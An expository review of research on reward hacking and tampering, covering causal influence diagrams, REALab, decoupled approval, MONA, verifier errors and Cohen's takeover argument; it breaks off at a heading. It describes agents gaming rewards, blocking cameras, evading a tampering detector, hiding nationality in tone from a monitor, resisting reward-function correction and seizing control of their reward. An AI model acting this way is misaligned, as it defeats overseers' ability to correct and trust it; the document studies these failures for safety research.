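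Sometimes designers know which answers go unchecked. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) consider a model that judges whether a program has a bug. A test can confirm the verdict "buggy" if the model supplies an input on which the program fails, but no test can confirm "correct". Suppose that "correct" always earns a reward of b, that a confirmed bug earns r, and that the model finds a failing input for a buggy program with probability p. When the program has a bug, an honest attempt earns pr on average and bluffing with "correct" earns b, so training should favour honesty if pr is greater than b. For a model with p = 0.735, r must be more than about 1.36 times b.

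In the experiments, no run above this threshold ended with the model mostly bluffing. Setting the reward for bugs too high caused the opposite error. When pr/b was 3, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. In this setting, knowing which verdict goes unchecked and the model's success rate substitutes for knowing the true reward for each program.

If designers do not know where the errors are, they cannot find them from the training record alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The complete record of training, including all prompts, answers, verdicts and model parameters, would be the same if every accepted answer were correct, so no monitor that uses only this record can detect that errors exist. Even a monitor given the information that errors exist is not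 guaranteed to identify any of them. No adjustment to training is guaranteed to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct answers rarer, because the record is equally consistent with the two groups being swapped. The proof has the same structure as the mirror worlds in the No Free Lunch theorem.

Training can also make the errors more common. Each update reinforces accepted errors in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so a larger share tends to grow faster. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, correctness kept improving when errors began as 10 percent of accepted answers. Correctness rose and then fell when the starting share was 30 percent, and fell throughout when it was 50 percent. Verifier reward rose in all three cases.

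The remedy is to audit some accepted answers to find out whether they are really correct. The method pushes the model away from the errors that the audits reveal, but removes any part of that push that would change how fast overall acceptance is growing. Since accepted answers are either correct or errors, any probability the correction takes from the errors goes to correct answers. The guarantee requires a correction strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward, and audits that cover all the errors the model produces or at least point training in the right direction.

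Moya and colleagues tested this on a model with half a billion parameters that had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of answers to new prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. After training with audits of a quarter of accepted answers, 95.2 percent were correct. The audits were always right, and the researchers had first trained the model on a fixed mixture that included correct answers and errors.

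Like a report from the safe laboratory in the decoupled setting, an audit is useful because its accuracy does not depend on the source under suspicion. How many audits a system needs depends on the error. In the arithmetic experiments, using a trusted verifier at every tenth training step was enough to turn a stalled run into a delayed one. Preventing collapse required the verifier at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

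## Incentives to tamper with the reward process, from 2019

The corruption function in a CRMDP is fixed, so the house robot cannot rewrite the program that scores the kitchen or talk its owner into giving higher marks. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and colleagues, 2019, revised 2021) removes this limit. It treats the reward process as part of the world that the agent can act on, and shows which designs give the agent a reason to change it.

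### Causal influence diagrams

Their main tool is the causal influence diagram, a drawing of a decision problem in which every node is a variable. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for all other variables. A solid arrow means one variable can affect another. A dotted arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides.

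A small diagram for the house robot has four nodes: the robot's action (a square), the kitchen (a circle), the scoring program (a circle) and the reward (a diamond). Solid arrows run from the action to the kitchen and to the scoring program, and from both of these to the reward. The action can therefore reach the reward by two routes:

- action → kitchen → reward
- action → scoring program → reward

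The designers want the robot to earn its reward through the kitchen, but nothing in the diagram closes the route through the program.

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. In a diagram, an agent can have such a goal for a variable only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. Designers can therefore remove the goal of changing the scoring program in two ways. They can delete the arrow from the action to the program, for instance by locking the computer in a safe, though Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get round most locks. Or they can change what the agent maximises so that no arrow runs from the program's future state to the reward, as most of the designs in the paper do.

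A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. If the scoring program already gives every kitchen the maximum score, the robot gains nothing by rewriting it, even though the diagram includes a path for doing so.

If every path from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to learn more from it. For example, a robot might switch on the light to see where the crumbs are, even though the light does not affect the score.

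### Changing the scorer and fooling it

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains this program. For example, some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain sequences of moves, and a capable agent might use it to set its own score. In input tampering, the agent leaves the program unchanged but falsifies the information that the program reads. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

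Reward corruption and sensory corruption need different remedies. A reward function is a program that takes a definite input, so an agent or a designer can run it on any input, including an imagined one, but no one can do this with the relation between a real kitchen and a camera image of it.

The paper's running example is a grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks. At each step the agent receives

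R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The intended values are +1 for θ_diamond and −1 for θ_rock, but the program starts with them swapped. If the agent steps on the user's tile, the user corrects both. Two other tiles each flip the sign of one value when the agent stands on them. The table gives the reward per step under three settings.

| In the goal area | Initial setting | Corrected by the user | Both set to +1 by the agent |
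|---|---|---|---|
| One rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A standard reinforcement learner maximises whatever number it will receive, so it sets both values to +1 and then collects rocks and diamonds alike.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

The simplest remedy changes one index in the agent's objective. At step k, a standard agent predicts the reward function θₜ that will be in force at each later step t, and maximises

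Σₜ R(Sₜ; θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state at step t. The altered agent predicts the future states but scores all of them with the reward function it has now:

Σₜ R(Sₜ; θₖ)

In the grid, the altered agent uses only the column for the initial setting. In that column, flipping the values and collecting one of each is worth 0 per step, while a rock alone is worth 1, so the agent has no reason to use the tiles that flip the values.

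Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. They think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, in a 2007 paper on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, and they list Dewey's 2011 paper among the earlier discussions. Abram Demski explained the idea plainly in *Stable Pointers to Value*, a 2017 online essay that also refers to Dewey. He imagined a box that calculates utility. An agent that learns to predict the box's output, and plans to make that output high, has a reason to open the box and modify it. If the agent instead uses the box to evaluate the futures it imagines, it uses the current box to evaluate even a future in which the box has been modified, so the modification itself adds nothing to that future's score.

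The difficulty is that the agent's goal may change while it is working. If the user corrects the reward function halfway through, an agent that has been moving rocks into the goal area starts moving them out again. Everitt and colleagues consider two ways an agent could treat this possibility.

An agent that takes a possible correction to its reward function into account predicts that it will stop collecting rocks afterwards. That outcome is bad by its current reward function, so it tries to prevent the correction. In the grid, this agent walks around the user, leaves the other tiles alone and gathers rocks. It resists corrections to a bad reward function as firmly as it resists accidental changes to a good one.

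Alternatively, the agent can plan as though it would make every later decision by its present reward function, whatever happens to that function. In its plans, the future reward function then has no effect on the total it maximises, so it is indifferent to changes in that function. In the grid, it walks over the user's tile on its way, receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended, but only because the user is standing on its route. An indifferent agent would not go out of its way to get a correction, or to stop an accident from scrambling its reward function. It also predicts its own later behaviour wrongly, so it may begin a long job that it will abandon after the next update.

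Technical details may determine which of these an ordinary learning algorithm resembles. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, resist such changes. Q-learning, which learns from the action it currently rates best, may naturally ignore them.

The proofs of these claims need assumptions that Everitt and colleagues say would be easy to miss without a diagram. The reward function must not affect the world except through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The reward must also depend only on the state of the world, not on later settings of the reward function. For an agent that foresees changes to its goal, the proof also requires that the reward function carry no information about how the world works.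 Otherwise the agent might alter the function's settings just to learn something from the user's reaction.

### Learning schemes that the agent cannot influence

An indifferent agent accepts corrections but never plans for them. Designers who want an agent that plans for corrections can use uninfluenceable learning, which Armstrong and colleagues defined and which treats corrections only as evidence about a goal that no action can change. CIRL is one example. The user's corrections still affect the reward, but only through the agent's later decisions, so the agent's only reason to influence them is to make them more informative.

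In the grid, an agent of this kind that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as it can, learns that diamonds are the goal and gathers them. If the grid also contained a source of corrections that the agent knew to be unreliable, the agent would learn nothing from it. An agent that is uncertain about its goal can also prepare for several possible goals, which may make it more careful about side effects.

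An agent that wants better information can still do harm. Everitt and colleagues mention one that forcefully interrogates its user. Such an agent also needs to know how likely each correction is under each possible goal. It never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn these likelihoods from experience, and the designers have to supply them. Likelihoods that assume a roughly rational user do not describe data that the agent has tampered with. If the likelihoods are wrong in the other direction, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative, which is also a way of resisting correction.

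Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual scheme does not need these likelihoods. The version here is based on what the user would have asked for under a fixed, safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. The agent can predict that the user would then have asked for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. The drawback is that it ignores any correction the user would not have made under the safe policy. Suppose the user sees the robot scratch the floor and adds a penalty for scratches. If the robot had stayed beside the user, there would have been no scratch and no penalty, so it disregards the new rule. Both learning schemes can also require a lot of computation.

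Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that an agent learns its goal by an uninfluenceable process and is also indifferent to changes in that process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the process with one that always returns the present reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

### Rewards computed from beliefs

None of this stops input tampering. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and the reward function counts diamonds in the same view. Stepping on one special tile adds a fake diamond to that view, as if the agent had taped a small picture to the camera lens. A standard agent fills all four tiles with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area. Judging the future by the present reward function does not help, because that function would also count the fake diamonds.

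One solution, mainly theoretical, is to base the reward function on the whole history of actions and observations, which shows exactly what the agent has done. In this grid, the function could give reward only if the agent goes one step up, one step right and then stops. Such a function exists for any task that some fixed policy can reliably perform. But designers who could write it would usually find it easier to program the policy directly, without any learning.

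The more practical solution builds on Hibbard's 2011 proposal and computes reward from the agent's belief about the world instead of the camera image. The agent knows that it taped the pictures on, so its belief can still contain the real positions of the diamonds. In this grid, trying to add a fifth fake clears all the fakes from view, so an agent that has kept track of the real diamonds will better predict what it sees next. As in Hibbard's coin example, training a model to predict observations does not favor tracking the real diamonds if no observation ever distinguishes them from the fakes.

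Belief-based rewards also need a reward function that can interpret the agent's internal states. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90 percent confidence in one state over another as (0.9, 0.1), and a different model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). If further training turned one representation into the other, the reward function would start to encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. The choice between resistance and indifference therefore arises again. An agent that foresees this problem may protect its model from further training, while one that ignores it will let the designers retrain the model but may then pursue something else. The agent could also gain by adopting any belief that the reward function misinterprets.

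An agent has more reason to tamper when it and the reward function use separate cameras, because it can put pictures over the reward function's lens and still see the world. If they share a camera, the pictures also block the agent's own view.

These results concern ideal planners and remove only the motive for tampering. Everitt and colleagues said the next step was to develop practical algorithms and test them in environments where tampering is possible.

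### REALab

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built *REALab*, a simulated three-dimensional world for tests of tampering. Ordinary simulators deliver reward through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect, but in REALab all feedback passes through registers, which are physical objects in that world. The main type of register is a pair of blocks, and the distance between them along one axis represents a number. To send a reward of 5, the system sets the blocks 5 units apart. The agent can push the blocks or carry them away. Moving the offset block falsifies only one reading, because the system repositions that block at the next step, while moving the base block falsifies every reading from then on.

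The formal model behind REALab extends the CRMDP. At each step the agent takes an action and may also send a query k. The supervisor answers with true feedback δ(s, k), which may be a reward, a demonstration or an opinion about an action. The agent's action produces a new state s′ before the feedback arrives, so the agent receives c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where c is the corruption function. In REALab, the physics of the blocks determines c, so nobody specifies it explicitly.

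In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple is worth 10. The large apple is in a locked room, which the agent can open by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. An ordinary reinforcement learner ignored the apples, went straight to the registers and carried them off, because moving a block changed its observed reward far more than any apple did.

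REALab measures tampering as the difference between the number written to a register and the number the agent reads. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the blocks in place. An agent can bump into a register by chance, so they recommend comparing each design with a baseline.

### Feedback on an independently chosen action

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used REALab to test a remedy. The agent learns from approval, a score that already accounts for an action's long-term consequences. It therefore only needs to choose the highest-scoring action at each step, without adding up later scores.

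Approval alone does not prevent tampering, because the score for an action arrives after the action, so the action can corrupt its own score. In the 2017 work on decoupled feedback, the agent learned about states other than the one it was in. Uesato and colleagues apply this idea to actions. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, a, asks the supervisor about the other, k, and learns only from the answer about k.

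Suppose the house robot can mop, which deserves an approval of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives at that step. It currently presses the button half the time. The table shows the average feedback it receives about each action.

| | Feedback on the action it takes | Feedback on an independent query |
|---|---|---|
| Mop | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |
| Press the button | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

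With ordinary feedback, pressing the button looks better than mopping by 9. With independent queries, the button inflates the scores of both actions equally, so mopping looks better by its true margin of 1.

The general argument uses the policy gradient, a standard rule for adjusting a policy π with parameters θ. After feedback d about action k in state s, the rule changes θ by an amount proportional to

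d · ∇ log π(k | s)

where ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which θ must move to make k more likely. Suppose that the corruption is an amount c(a) that depends only on the action taken, so that d = δ(s, k) + c(a). The average update is then

E[(δ(s, k) + c(a)) · ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(a)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The agent draws a and k independently, which is why the last term splits into a product of two averages. The second of these averages is zero:

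E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σₖ π(k | s) · ∇π(k | s)/π(k | s) = ∇ Σₖ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all actions add up to 1 whatever θ is, so their sum has no gradient. Only the term with the true approval remains, so the average update is the same as it would be without corruption, though single updates are noisier. In the ordinary method k and a are the same action, so the product does not split. The extra term ∇E[c(a)] then remains and pushes the policy towards the actions that corrupt the feedback most. None of this depends on the supervisor recognising tampering.

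The derivation fails when the corruption depends on the query. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandising if it raises the feedback specifically for queries about itself. Suppose the robot's button plays an advertisement for button-pressing, which leads the owner to add 10 to any score for pressing and nothing to a score for mopping. If the robot presses the button with probability p, queries about pressing return 10p on average and queries about mopping return 1. The corruption no longer cancels, and training favours the button once p exceeds 0.1. Below that, mopping has the higher average, so training lowers p further. Uesato and colleagues suspect that, more generally, the method can work despite such actions if they start out rare, but they did not prove it.

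A jammed sensor also violates the assumption, because it replaces the feedback instead of adding to it. If pressing the button makes the reading 10 regardless of the answer, queries about mopping average (1 − p) × 1 + 10p and queries about pressing average 10p. The difference keeps the right sign but shrinks to 1 − p. If the jam is permanent, every later reading is 10 and the robot learns nothing more.

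The method also assumes that the supervisor's approval is accurate. The supervisor must foresee the consequences of each action, including actions the agent never takes, and Uesato and colleagues admit that this may be harder than judging what the agent did.

### Tampering rates in REALab

Uesato and colleagues trained neural-network agents on the apple task and counted an episode as tampering if a register was ever wrong by more than 10. They tried decoupling with both policy gradients and Q-learning.

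| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

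The agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain from touching the registers, so it touched them only by accident, at a rate of 6 percent. Decoupled approval with policy gradients reduced contact to the same rate.

But most of the fall from 78 percent happened before decoupling. The approval agents that asked about their own actions tampered in only 18 and 26 percent of episodes. They looked only one step ahead, so they never travelled to a register to tamper, but they tampered when apple-gathering brought them next to one. Decoupling accounts for the rest of the fall. All the approval came from a network that Uesato and colleagues had trained with access to the true rewards, so these agents probably had better guidance than human supervisors would provide. Each result is an average of only two training runs, though tampering rates for the approval agents differed by less than 3 percentage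 points between runs.

The experiment with a detector suggests that detecting tampering, a more obvious remedy, is not enough on its own. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an ordinary agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained against the detector learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without being detected. Uesato and colleagues conclude that detection works best alongside a method that gives the agent no reason to tamper.

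### MONA and the blocked camera

Experiments with approval agents in REALab had shown that looking only one step ahead removes much of the tampering by itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) made this the central idea of *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"). MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent must take at least two steps to get the unintended reward, such as blocking a camera and then cheating out of its sight.

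An ordinary agent chooses the action that maximises its immediate reward plus all the reward it expects later. A MONA agent maximises only

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with what comes afterwards. All foresight in training therefore comes from the overseer. If blocking the camera brings no immediate reward and the overseer sees no point in it, training does not reinforce it, even if the overseer has never thought of cameras as something to protect. Farquhar and colleagues state this with a causal influence diagram, in which no path leads from the present action to later rewards in the agent's objective. A path to the present approval remains, so the agent still has an incentive to mislead its overseer about the action it is taking now.

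Camera Dropbox is a small gridworld for testing sensor tampering. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera's line of sight with a box, which lets it continue and earn the reward twice. If the intended route takes 10 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 25, the returns are 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, so an agent that maximizes total return over the episode blocks the camera.

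Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives exact rates from the files that the original researchers released for their neural-network agents.

| | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Intended behaviour | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The contrast is very clear, but Farquhar and colleagues used ideal approval, computed from a policy that already did the task as intended. They also added noise to the approval and varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With noisier approval, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task, and looking further ahead made it more likely to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, there was some intermediate number of steps at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera.

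Two further experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made poor code look good. With MONA, the model's code scored lower on the model's own tests and higher on independent ones.

In the other test, the model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In this artificial dataset, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. Ordinary training led the model to convey nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did not do this. The monitor may have had little to do with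 the use of tone, because when Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, the model still used tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

### The cost in capability

MONA gives up strategies whose value the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo's Move 37 in its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer scoring the move in advance would have marked it down, so a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn it. In Go, where the reward is exactly right, losing such moves has no benefit. Where the reward can be wrong, a strategy the overseer cannot understand may be a discovery or an exploit, and MONA excludes both. For this reason, in January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did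 not recommend MONA for current systems and described it as preparation for more capable ones.

It also does not prevent single-step hacking. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises the expected test inputs and returns the stored answers. Designers can shorten the steps until an overseer can judge each one, but nobody knows how short the steps would have to be for a very capable system.

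An overseer could recover some capability by letting an action's actual results influence its approval. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task, scoring each summary by passing it to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and checking the decision. The model soon learned again to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to it. If the overseer plays out the whole episode in the real environment and bases approval on the final reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Approval that depends only on the overseer's own predictions is safer but allows fewer strategies. Farquhar and colleagues left the options between these two extremes to future work.

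Heath made a start on this in March 2026, testing only Camera Dropbox. He replaced the ideal approval with two simple classifiers trained on examples of behaviour. One estimates the probability that an action is part of the intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability that it is part of hacking. The approval is the difference between the two. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the intended task in only 11.9 percent of episodes, compared with 99.9 percent under ideal approval.

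This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that with longer training the agent might either regain the missing ability or start blocking the camera again.

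## Whether trained agents come to pursue the reward signal: the dispute since 2022

Most results on tampering incentives describe an agent that plans ahead to maximise some version of its reward. But the systems people train are mostly neural networks, and nobody explicitly programs them to choose actions that maximise reward. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether such a network would come to pursue its reward signal anyway. If it would, the theorems about ideal agents predict how capable systems will behave, but otherwise they may not apply to any agent being built.

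### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would take over its reward channel because of what it can and cannot learn from reward. Their thought experiment starts with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, with a number between 0 and 1. The box is always right, so a badly chosen goal cannot explain what follows. A camera points at the display, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the software's output as its reward.

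The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. Its reward could equal the number on the box (the distal hypothesis) or the number the camera reads (the proximal hypothesis). If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always been the same, so no past reward favours either hypothesis.

The agent can test the two hypotheses against each other by holding a piece of paper in front of the lens. Suppose the box shows 0.7 and the paper says 1. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.7 and the proximal one predicts 1. The agent will always receive 1, because its reward is whatever number comes through the camera. This is why Cohen and his co-authors say that no observation can refute the idea that we were satisfied by the sending of the reward. The proximal hypothesis is much like the sensor-reading utility function that caused problems for value reinforcement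 learning in 2016, which also fitted every reading, true or false.

In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen discussed having designers correct the agent by pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count" whenever paper covers the lens. The agent can then believe that reward is what the camera reads as long as nobody presses the button, which also fits all the data and is only slightly more complicated. Cohen thinks designers might be able to add so many complications that the agent never takes the proximal hypothesis seriously, but he knows of no worked-out method.

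### Six assumptions

In the interview, Cohen gave the argument's assumptions in this order:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of information.
3. Before testing, it does not consider the distal hypothesis far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Testing costs little.
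5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control over its reward. Cohen thinks this would mean taking over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to test the two hypotheses, and some invented numbers show why. Suppose the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 0.2. The box shows 0.7 at every step while the agent does its work. If the proximal hypothesis is right, the agent could use the paper to get 1 instead, a gain of 0.3 per step. It has 1,000 steps left, and the test takes one step and costs at most that step's reward, which cannot exceed 1. The expected gain over the remaining steps is

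0.2 × 0.3 × 999 ≈ 60

against a cost of at most 1. The test would still be worthwhile if the agent gave the proximal hypothesis a probability of only 0.4 percent. But with five steps left, the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.3 × 4 = 0.24, which may not cover the cost.

The last two assumptions lead from the agent's test to a catastrophe. Once the agent accepts the proximal hypothesis, its best plan is to ensure that nothing ever interferes with the number the camera reads. People would switch off an agent that merely taped paper to the lens, so it would first need to be able to stop them. It would also keep seeking more security, because raising its chance of permanent maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ is still an improvement. The agent would use any available energy to do this, including energy that people need to grow food. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that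 deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

These two assumptions are much stronger than the first four, and the timing of any tampering depends on them. Cohen doubts that weaker agents would show a milder form of this behaviour, because an agent that cannot prevent people from switching it off has good reason not to provoke them. If he is right, a weaker agent's good behaviour is weak evidence of how a stronger one would act.

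### Where the argument does not apply

An agent that only plays chess does not satisfy the third assumption. The hypothesis "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than "I am on a planet where a computer simulates chess games and sends me a number", so a rational planner would spend no time on the second. It is also hard to see how any chess move could test it.

An agent that cares only about its next few rewards does not meet the fourth assumption, because a test takes up too much of the time it cares about. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to improve its rewards over the next hour. But he warns that if a clock determines when the hour ends, and the agent could break it in an hour and a half, designers should consider how long it takes to break the clock rather than to take over the world.

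One can also attack the fifth assumption. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent that works in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text and types in rewards. The agent maximises only the rewards of the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps give a reward of 0. Anything the agent causes outside the room therefore happens too late to raise those rewards. They prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor would, provided its hypotheses include the true one. Like AIXI, the agent needs too much computation to be built.

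The sealed room limits the consequences of reward corruption but does not prevent it, because the agent can still flatter or mislead the operator to get higher marks. Cohen accepts this because the harm reaches only one person's mind and the designers can keep adjusting the system until its answers are useful.

### Reward as reinforcement

In the same year, Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimisation target of trained agents. He had in mind policy-gradient methods, in which reward only scales the update that makes the action just taken more likely, strengthening whatever computation led to that action. The network receives observations and produces actions, but it need not receive the reward as an input, represent it internally or pursue it.

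Suppose the house robot's owner presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens the parts of the robot's network that were active at the time, which are the parts that deal with rubbish and bins. Much later, the robot learns that the button causes these changes. It can now predict that if it pressed the button itself, it would become a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor. That outcome is bad by the standard it has acquired, so it leaves the button alone. Hibbard's self-modifying agent kept its utility function for much the same reason, but that function was explicit from the start, whereas Turner expects training to produce the robot's aims.

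Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses the reward over completing the task when it can't have both. Neither a boat that circles a lagoon for points nor a program that stores the answers to its tests meets this definition. Both have found unintended ways to score well, which an agent can do without pursuing the reward signal itself.

On this account, several familiar arguments that trained agents will pursue reward are weaker than they look. Some learning algorithms are proven to converge to the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs apply only if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. Similarly, people don't become addicted to a drug they have never taken, however rewarding it would be.

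Training does select for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward. Evolution selected people for having many descendants, yet few people make that their main aim. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize its reward channel, but he denies that real systems become more like AIXI as they improve.

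Cohen gave two answers to this on Hear This Idea. The first was that evolution is a poor comparison because it is slow and can adapt organisms only to what has actually happened. Sperm banks have not existed long enough for it to adapt people to them. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can simulate such cases and train on them before they occur.

His second and more important answer concerns an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty times each. To do well, it must learn in the first few attempts what counts as success in each game, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as information about its goal. It can then falsify that observation, whether people describe it as wanting reward or wanting a high score. Cohen also doubts that any system could collect far more reward than a person can unless it was trying to.

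The video-game argument applies to agents that keep learning their task from feedback while they act. A network with fixed weights that receives no feedback after training has none to falsify. Chatbots are an intermediate case, because users praise and correct them during a conversation. Cohen's example is a chatbot that takes "perfect, that's great" as its sign of success and could look for other ways to make those words appear.

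### Reward as evidence about one's own values

John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed a third account in 2024. They begin with the fact that people revise their beliefs about their own values. Someone may think they want a certain career, for example, then try it and find it dull. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell propose that the evidence for such beliefs is the reward signals the brain receives.

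Their example is a person eating escamoles, a Mexican dish. The first bite is delicious, so the person concludes that escamoles are good. The person then learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers their estimate of how good the food is. But the person realises that people have a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouths, which would cause disgust whether or not they valued the food. The disgust is therefore weak evidence, and the person partly restores the estimate. Lorell compares this to seeing a wet pavement and then noticing that the sprinklers are on. The sprinklers explain the water, so rain becomes less likely.

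Invented probabilities make the step clearer. Suppose a diner starts with a probability of 0.5 that they value a dish. With ordinary food, the probability of disgust is 0.1 if they value the dish and 0.9 if they don't, so feeling disgust should lower their estimate to 0.1. With insects, the aversion raises the two probabilities of disgust to 0.8 and 0.95. Feeling disgust should then lower the estimate only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.95), or about 0.46. The calculation for the wet reward sensor had the same form, with the short circuit in place of the aversion.

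One objection is that nothing determines which reward signals count as errors. If someone interferes with a person's reward signals, that person could say the new signals misrepresent their values or accept them as part of those values. Both descriptions fit all the evidence, so two people who disagree cannot settle the matter.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that this is normal for latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses but nobody observes directly. For example, in the standard model of an ideal gas, temperature sets the spread of the particles' velocities. Even someone who knew every velocity would have some uncertainty about the temperature, yet temperature is still meaningful and useful. If two people with similar reward signals disagree about their values, the difference lies in their priors, which are presumably built into their brains.

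The comparison with temperature shows that a quantity can be real enough to reason about without being fully determined by the data. Uncertainty about temperature shrinks as the number of particles grows, from about 8 percent with 100 particles to less than one part in a billion with 10²⁰. In the disputed case, however, observing more altered signals does not reduce the uncertainty, because both descriptions predict them equally well. This case is closer to the mirror worlds of the corrupt reward MDP, where the outcome depends entirely on the agent's prior.

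It is also unclear what reward is evidence about. Wentworth and Lorell accept that values are "fictional" in roughly the way Harry Potter is. People can learn about him and be wrong about him, but they see him only on a page or a screen. Similarly, they observe values only through the reward signal. Another critic replied that "learning about" something implies that beliefs converge on a fact, whereas human desires may simply change.

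Wentworth and Lorell make their claim about people, not trained networks. If a trained system worked this way, it could discount a false reward, as Everitt and colleagues' CR agent does. But the CR agent treats reward as evidence about what its designers intended, whereas a system like Wentworth and Lorell's diner would treat reward as evidence about its own values, and could discount a correct reward as easily as a false one.

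### Where the accounts part

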